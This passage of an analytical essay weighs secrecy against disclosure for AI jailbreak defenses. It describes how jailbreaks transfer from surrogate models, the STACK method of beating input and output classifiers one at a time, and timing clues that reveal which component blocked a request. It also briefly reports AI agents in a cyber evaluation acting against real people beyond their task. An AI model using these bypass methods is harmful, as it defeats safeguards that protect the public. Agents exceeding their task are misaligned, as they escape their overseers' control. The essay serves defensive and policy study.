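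These results suggest that jailbreaks transfer fairly reliably between related models and from strong models to weak ones, but not from small open models to the best-defended commercial ones. A low transfer rate can still be enough for an attacker who needs only one success. If each prepared jailbreak had an independent 2% chance of transferring, an attacker who tried 100 of them would have an 87% chance of at least one success, using 100 queries instead of 660,000. In practice the chance would be lower, because jailbreaks from the same surrogate tend to fail for the same reasons.

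### STACK at two levels of access

Most of these studies attacked the model itself. Angell and colleagues recommend relying more on separate classifiers, because an attacker who imitates a model also reproduces weaknesses in its refusals. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether attacks on classifiers also transfer.

The target was an open model, Qwen3-14B, with input and output classifiers built on Gemma 2. The test requests were for help with weapons and had no plausible harmless purpose. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model rated it fully convincing and specific. The surrogate defense used classifiers built on Qwen3 instead of Gemma 2, with a much simpler prompt. The costs in the table cover the search for text that gets past the classifiers.

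| Attack | What the attacker learned from the target | Success | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP, an existing attack that rewords requests | Nothing used to adjust the attack | 0% | No search |
| STACK | Which component blocked each request | 71% | 507 GPU-hours, about $1,000 |
| STACK, developed on the surrogate | Meant to be only whether the whole system answered | 33% | 15 GPU-hours, about $30 |

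A GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processor, here an Nvidia H100. These figures exclude the considerable GPU time that McKenzie and colleagues used to try out settings. The classifiers stopped PAP, which had succeeded 99% of the time without them.

The transferred attack needed only 40 queries to the target per harmful request, so it was less likely to trigger monitoring than the attack that searched on the target. But it succeeded less than half as often.

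### The gap between 71% and 33%

The two attacks differed in more than whether the system hid which component blocked a request, so the difference of 38 percentage points cannot be attributed to that alone. Some of the other differences would widen the gap, and others would narrow it.

The attacker using the surrogate could see its classifiers' exact scores, while the attacker on the real system saw only which component had blocked each request. The search on the surrogate also used different practice texts, allowed less added text, and had about 1/34 of the computing time. With equal computing time, it might have found a stronger attack, in which case 33% understates how well attacks can transfer.

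Other choices may have made the 33% figure too high. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues selected the transferred candidates by testing them against the target's individual components, which an outsider could not do. They note that an outsider could test combinations on the whole system instead. Ten candidates for each of the two classifiers make 100 combinations, so trying each on ten requests would take 1,000 queries. A more efficient search would need fewer, but the attack would no longer be nearly invisible to monitoring.

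The transferred attack would also succeed close to 0% of the time against streaming output classifiers, which read the answer while the model is writing it, whatever the operator kept secret. Many commercial classifiers work this way. The attack worked only because the classifiers it targeted saw the complete answer before deciding, and McKenzie and colleagues could not get a version suited to streaming classifiers to transfer.

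The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. A larger classifier trained for the task might share fewer mistakes with a downloadable surrogate. Isolating the value of hiding the blocking component would have required running the same attack twice on the same budget, with and without that information.

They did find that such information helps against commercial systems. They developed a universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4 using a different attack based on the same idea of beating one component at a time. It worked on 79 of 100 harmful requests about biological weapons, and on all 100 when a language model could reword them. Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request. They also jailbroke GPT-5, which revealed this indirectly. Anthropic and OpenAI have since fixed some of the weaknesses.

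The automated search failed on Opus 4 when McKenzie and colleagues used it alone, because the classifier blocked every attempt, so they could not tell which changes helped. It became useful only after they found a partial bypass by hand. They add that Anthropic would have closed their account for the volume of harmful requests if the company had not approved the experiment.

### Whether the proposed fixes are obscurity

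McKenzie and colleagues recommend four changes. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, one can ask whether each change would still help if attackers knew the operator had made it.

The main model could write every refusal, including those that a classifier triggered, so that all refusals look alike. An attacker who knows this still can't tell which component stopped a particular request. This differs from the usual kind of obscurity because it withholds a new fact each time instead of depending on one secret that can leak permanently. It could keep working as long as the operator leaves no other clues, though it would have some drawbacks for honest users. It would not stop an attacker who develops the attack on a substitute system, since he doesn't rely on knowing which component refused.

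A request that an input classifier blocks usually gets a faster reply than one that the main model answers. The operator can hide this timing difference by sending every request through all stages, even after one stage has flagged it. This defense doesn't rely on secrecy, because an attacker who knows about it gains nothing. Cryptographers take similar precautions because attackers have recovered secret keys by timing a server's replies.

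Making response times uniform should protect the system until someone finds another indirect clue, but it can be expensive. Anthropic's newer system saves money by sending only about 5.5% of traffic to its larger classifier. Sending all traffic there would give that classifier about 18 times as much work. Delaying the faster replies instead would take less computing but make users wait.

Companies should keep safeguard models and closely related models private. That means not releasing them for download or selling them as separate moderation services, since attackers could practice on either. This is obscurity in the sense that the protection depends on attackers not having the weights, and a leak would end it permanently. But weights are easier to keep secret than a design because they are large files that customers never need to hold.

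Secrecy can no longer protect a classifier that is already public. An attacker can use Yang and colleagues' method to identify which of several public classifiers a chatbot uses, and then download it. A private classifier may be safe for longer, but an attacker can train an imitation on its answers. Yao and colleagues conclude that this is practical, but they did not develop new jailbreaks on their imitations and try them on the original systems, so it is unclear how much protection privacy still gives. A separate moderation service would make imitation easier, because the attacker could collect decisions from the classifier alone.

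McKenzie and colleagues suggest making safeguard models less like public ones, either by fine-tuning a classifier on private data or by starting from a base model that is not public. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the second option is considerably safer, since fine-tuned models kept many of the weaknesses of their public base. They studied models' refusals rather than classifiers, but classifiers built on public language models may well inherit weaknesses in the same way. Anthropic already follows this advice in its newer system, where the larger classifier is built on Claude Haiku 4.5, whose weights are not public.

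An unusual classifier is protected by its difference from other models even when attackers know about that difference, because they still have no good surrogate for it. But if its weights leak, they have a perfect one. Even without a leak, surrogates may improve as attackers train them on the system's answers or as new public models happen to resemble the classifier. The operator can check for this by regularly testing whether attacks developed on the latest public models work on its own classifier.

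Few small companies can afford to train their own base model. They could at least avoid disclosing which public model they used, since withholding this made a large difference in Tan and colleagues' tests. But an attacker has few models to try. If there are 20 likely base models, the attacker can prepare a jailbreak on each and send all 20.

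## Who should be told how a defense works

An operator that follows Kerckhoffs's principle designs its defense on the assumption that attackers know how it works, but it still has to decide whom to tell. It can tell everyone, a few vetted testers, official auditors or nobody outside the company, and it can tell each group different things. For example, Anthropic has published the architecture of its classifiers but has given their scores to government testers.

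| Who knows the design | What people outside the company can check | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Whether the design is sensible and the company's tests were fair | Everything the company discloses, permanently |
| Vetted testers | How well the defense holds against informed attackers, as far as the testers may publish it | Nothing, unless a tester leaks |
| Official auditors | Whether the company did what it promised or what a law requires | Nothing, unless an auditor leaks |
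| No one outside | Only what they can learn by using the product | Only what he can learn by using the product |

Testers try to break the defense. Auditors compare a company's conduct with a standard, and may never attempt a jailbreak.

Kerckhoffs objected to secrets that many people had to hold, and the number of people who know how a jailbreak defense works matters too. Suppose n people act independently. If each has a probability r of leaking the design within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If each has a probability s of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The table uses invented values of 0.1% for r and 5% for s. In its last row, n is the number of people who took part in Anthropic's first bounty program.

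| People informed | Someone finds the flaw | Someone leaks the design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 2% |
| 60 | 95% | 6% |
| 183 | more than 99.9% | 17% |

With these values, the first 60 people are well worth informing, but the next 123 add more risk of a leak than chance of finding the flaw. Real testers are not independent, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. A varied group of 20 may therefore find more than a uniform group of 60.

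### What computer security suggests

Computer security researchers mostly favor openness. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) examine which of the field's reasons for openness apply to AI. They grant that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but object that relying on this creates a false sense of security and that secrecy tends to weaken systems indirectly over the years. They do not call for disclosing every detail.

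Hall and colleagues recommend that AI developers publish explicit threat models, which state what a system does and does not guarantee, against which threats and under what conditions. They want these to be complete enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether the system is meant to withstand it. They argue that a threat model is useful even when nobody can fully specify a system's requirements, so the recommendation also suits filters for "harmful" text.

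A threat model for a classifier might state that it is expected to withstand one person with an ordinary account and 10,000 queries, but not a group with 3,000 accounts. A reader could then judge whether the tests matched the claim. An attacker would learn roughly how many accounts and queries he needs, but not how to use them to get past the classifier.

Hall and colleagues next argue that outside scrutiny finds errors, quoting the programmers' saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Their main example is anonymization. Companies and governments treated supposedly anonymous data as safe to publish until researchers identified people in data released by AOL and Netflix. These public attacks made organizations more cautious, and researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for reasoning about some of these risks.

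The parallel with jailbreak defenses is imperfect. Many organizations were publishing data with similar methods, and each needed the warning. Under Swire's model, publishing the flaws of a hosted classifier would help fewer defenders, although other companies with similar classifiers could learn from those flaws.

The third argument is about public trust. Most people cannot evaluate a cipher or a classifier, and often cannot avoid systems that depend on one. They rely on what Hall and colleagues call public trust mechanisms, such as certification in civil engineering and extensive testing in medicine. Hall and colleagues think AI needs transparent practices to support similar mechanisms. This argument supports telling auditors how a defense works at least as well as it supports telling everyone, because a certificate lets the public rely on an auditor who has seen the details for them.

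Hall and colleagues also concede a drawback of disclosure. Developers optimize AI systems, including their guardrails, for measures that only approximate what they want, and people can game a measure more easily once they know it. Full disclosure can therefore make a system less useful for its purpose, a problem that they say "does not have a good analogue in security". For example, a classifier's score only approximates harmfulness, and an attacker who knows what lowers the score can look for harmful text that scores low.

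Spam filters and banks' fraud checks seem fairly close analogues, since they also score behavior that people can change once they know the rules. The concession is important in any case, because Hall and colleagues add that an analysis without these measures would probably be significantly incomplete. Testers therefore need some of the same information that would most help attackers, which is a reason to give it to testers and withhold it from the public. Hall and colleagues argue from experience in security and do not measure how much disclosure helps testers or attackers.

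### What government testers learned

Anthropic and OpenAI have both worked with UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access. The testers received prototype classifiers before release and could see the classifiers' scores. Anthropic also gave them details of the architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities, and its content policy, including specific prohibited requests. They could attack an unprotected model first and then adapt the attack to versions with more and more safeguards.

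The testers found that false statements in the text being checked could mislead early classifiers, and that disguising or splitting up a request could get it past them. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just patching that weakness. The testers also built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers had access to internal policy guidance, unreleased prototypes and models with some guardrails removed. They could also read the reasoning OpenAI's monitoring models wrote when judging a conversation. OpenAI turned off account bans for the testers and selectively disabled other defenses so that they could study one component at a time.

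UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to further training of the classifiers, while others concerned ordinary configuration errors that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. Toward the end, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks for the full system, but only by using sophisticated techniques and triggering so many flags that a normal user would probably have been banned.

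CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access had helped CAISI's team understand the product's architecture. The team found two software flaws that it first thought no attacker could exploit, then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

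The institutes confirm the collaboration in general terms. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mentions non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, credits CAISI's work with concrete improvements. But the detailed accounts come from the companies, and neither company describes a second team that attacked the same systems without inside knowledge, so the accounts do not show how many of these flaws such a team would have missed.

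OpenAI says some of the failures would have been much harder for malicious users to find. Anthropic writes that its documents let testers choose promising targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". Both statements support informed testing, but they also imply that the same documents would help an attacker. An operator can accept both conclusions by briefing the testers and guarding the documents.

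Cooperation continued into 2026 with the work on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, but it depended on the companies' consent. In September, Kelly reported that Anthropic had refused to submit new models to UK AISI. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

### What bounty hunters learn

Participants in bug bounties usually know less about a defense than government testers do. In Anthropic's public test of February 2025, for example, they knew the general design but, unlike government testers, did not see the classifiers' scores.

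Participants may also have to accept restrictions on what they can say. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes programs at OpenAI and Anthropic for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to be accepted, sign a nondisclosure agreement and submit findings that the company grades by a rubric the researcher cannot see. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, so both know the process and have an interest in changing it.

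They want companies to publish the rubric in enough detail for an expert to tell whether a jailbreak qualifies as severe. Outsiders could then notice if a company graded its own failures too leniently. A full rubric for weapons questions might reveal technical details needed for a correct answer, but a company could publish the criteria and keep the reference answers private.

Anthropic says bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle weaknesses that require deep technical knowledge. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarizes advice from UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The two agencies advise companies to define what counts as success, deal with known weaknesses before opening a program, and make reports easy to reproduce. They warn that handling the reports can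 take a lot of work and that a program does not in itself make a model safer. They leave open how public such programs should be.

### Keeping an attack secret

Someone who discovers a jailbreak also has to decide whom to tell. The usual compromise in ordinary software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company first and publishes after a delay. Davies and colleagues did this with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, giving the companies at least six weeks' notice. They still withheld the code, the texts that had worked and some details of the method when they published.

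Delaying disclosure makes sense when a repair will make the information harmless. UK AISI says this attack is a general method, not a flaw that one patch could remove. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, says machine learning vulnerabilities are often harder to identify precisely than ordinary software flaws but can be easy to exploit.

A delay can still help if the company uses the time to make the attack harder to carry out, for example by adding countermeasures or improving its monitoring. Withholding the code then adds some protection, because the attack is hard to reproduce without it.

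How much a delay helps also depends on how soon somebody else would find the same attack. If independent discoveries happen at random, about once a year on average, there is an 11% chance of one during a six-week delay. If they happen about once a month, the chance is 75%. At the monthly rate, attackers will probably have the method before publication, and the delay mostly keeps it from defenders who were not told. A finder can reduce this problem by privately telling every company whose models may be affected.

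Different parts of a finding should also be published after different delays. Once a company has trained its classifier on the exact text of a jailbreak, publishing that text does less harm, unless it still works on other companies' models. Working code for a general attack may remain dangerous for years. Knowing that a universal jailbreak exists gives attackers little practical help, but it is immediately useful to customers and governments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly propose that nondisclosure agreements cover harmful answers and complete prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed.

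The current agreements are much broader. Anthropic's program for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that it is unclear whether participants may tell a second company whose model has the same weakness. If participants stay silent, the second company's customers remain exposed and the first company's are no safer.

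A researcher who refuses to sign has few good options. Posting a dangerous jailbreak on social media gives it to everyone, and keeping it private means the company doesn't learn of it. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programs they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

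Anthropic treats cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 differently. Anyone can report one without a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies and publish after agreeing on the timing, but Anthropic does not pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure rather than to how dangerous the two kinds of jailbreak are, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its release over its cyber capabilities. Another reason may be that software companies can repair programs that a jailbroken model helped someone attack, while nobody can take back instructions for a biological weapon.

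In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them, inform all affected companies and coordinate publication. They would model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that center. A clearinghouse would solve the problem of telling only one company, but it would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, so a break-in there could do more damage than one at a single company.

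### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's law, the earliest of the three. New York's is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Its final version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Illinois's is SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

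| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it handles the same subjects | As in California, from 2028 |
| Published with each new model | Summary of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
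| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Same | Same |
| Access to unredacted material | Developer must keep it for five years | Same | Same, and the auditor may see it |

The ten subjects include how the developer reduces catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, and how it uses outsiders to assess whether its measures work. None of the laws specifically requires a company to publish a classifier's design, weights or thresholds. If such details appeared in a required document, the company could probably redact them to protect public safety. It would have to describe what kind of information it removed and why, but only as far as its security concerns allow.

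The laws also don't require a company to publish what outside evaluators knew about the defense. A company could truthfully report that experts had tested its safeguards even if those experts had only black-box access. Readers might then mistake an estimate of how the defense performs against uninformed attackers for the worst case. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may discourage the boldest claims, but they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

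A universal jailbreak would not automatically count as a critical safety incident that the company has to report to the state. The category in the definitions most relevant to jailbreaks is harm that results from a catastrophic risk, so a company that learned of a jailbreak before anyone had used it to cause such harm would generally not have to report it. The theft of a classifier's design would not count by itself either.

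The Illinois audit has no equivalent in the other two states (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect this material, the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read it on company premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive a redacted copy.

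Illinois thus lets one outsider, the auditor, see secrets that the public and even the state may not. But the auditor checks compliance with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, and the law does not require the auditor to attack anything. An auditor could find that a developer had carried out every test it promised, even if none of its testers had been told how the defense worked. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The law prohibits financial interests between them and payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again.

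### Confidential testing or public scrutiny

Confidential testing lets a company give skilled people information it could not sensibly publish, and only a few people have to keep the secret. The testers can attack a prototype before anyone relies on it, see why a classifier made a mistake and help check the fix. Testers who work for the government may also know things about weapons that neither the company nor the public knows. OpenAI makes part of this case in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, arguing that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no state can fully replicate the necessary expertise, resources and access.

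One objection to confidential testing is that the public has to trust both the tester and the company. A company that can withdraw access can choose when its defense faces a hard test, and an agreement that restricts publication may hide a bad result. Governments keep secrets too. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities. Secret test questions can stop developers from training a model to pass the test, but an unpublished framework also stops outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good.

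Official testers can also make serious mistakes. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AI agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. The incident is a reason to check testers' security before giving them a company's secrets, although it did not involve a leaked safeguard.

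Public scrutiny does not depend on a company's goodwill. People whom a jailbreak could harm did not choose the company's testers, but with public evidence they, or experts they trust, can judge the company. Dille (November 2026) reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office had obtained detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite their guardrails. Because this result is public, anyone can ask the four companies about it.

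The reply to this argument is that people can learn that a safeguard failed without learning how it works. Publishing a detailed design would help a few independent researchers, but a determined attacker could read it too. Many of those researchers could instead become vetted testers, as long as the company does not choose all of them and lets them publish their results.

The public would then need to know how much access the testers had, how many queries they used, how often they succeeded and whether the company had since changed the defense. These facts reveal little about how to carry out an attack. Readers could not check that the company had reported them correctly, but an auditor with access to the unredacted records could. The Illinois law gives auditors the access they would need, but it does not require companies to run tests with informed attackers or to publish what their testers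 knew.
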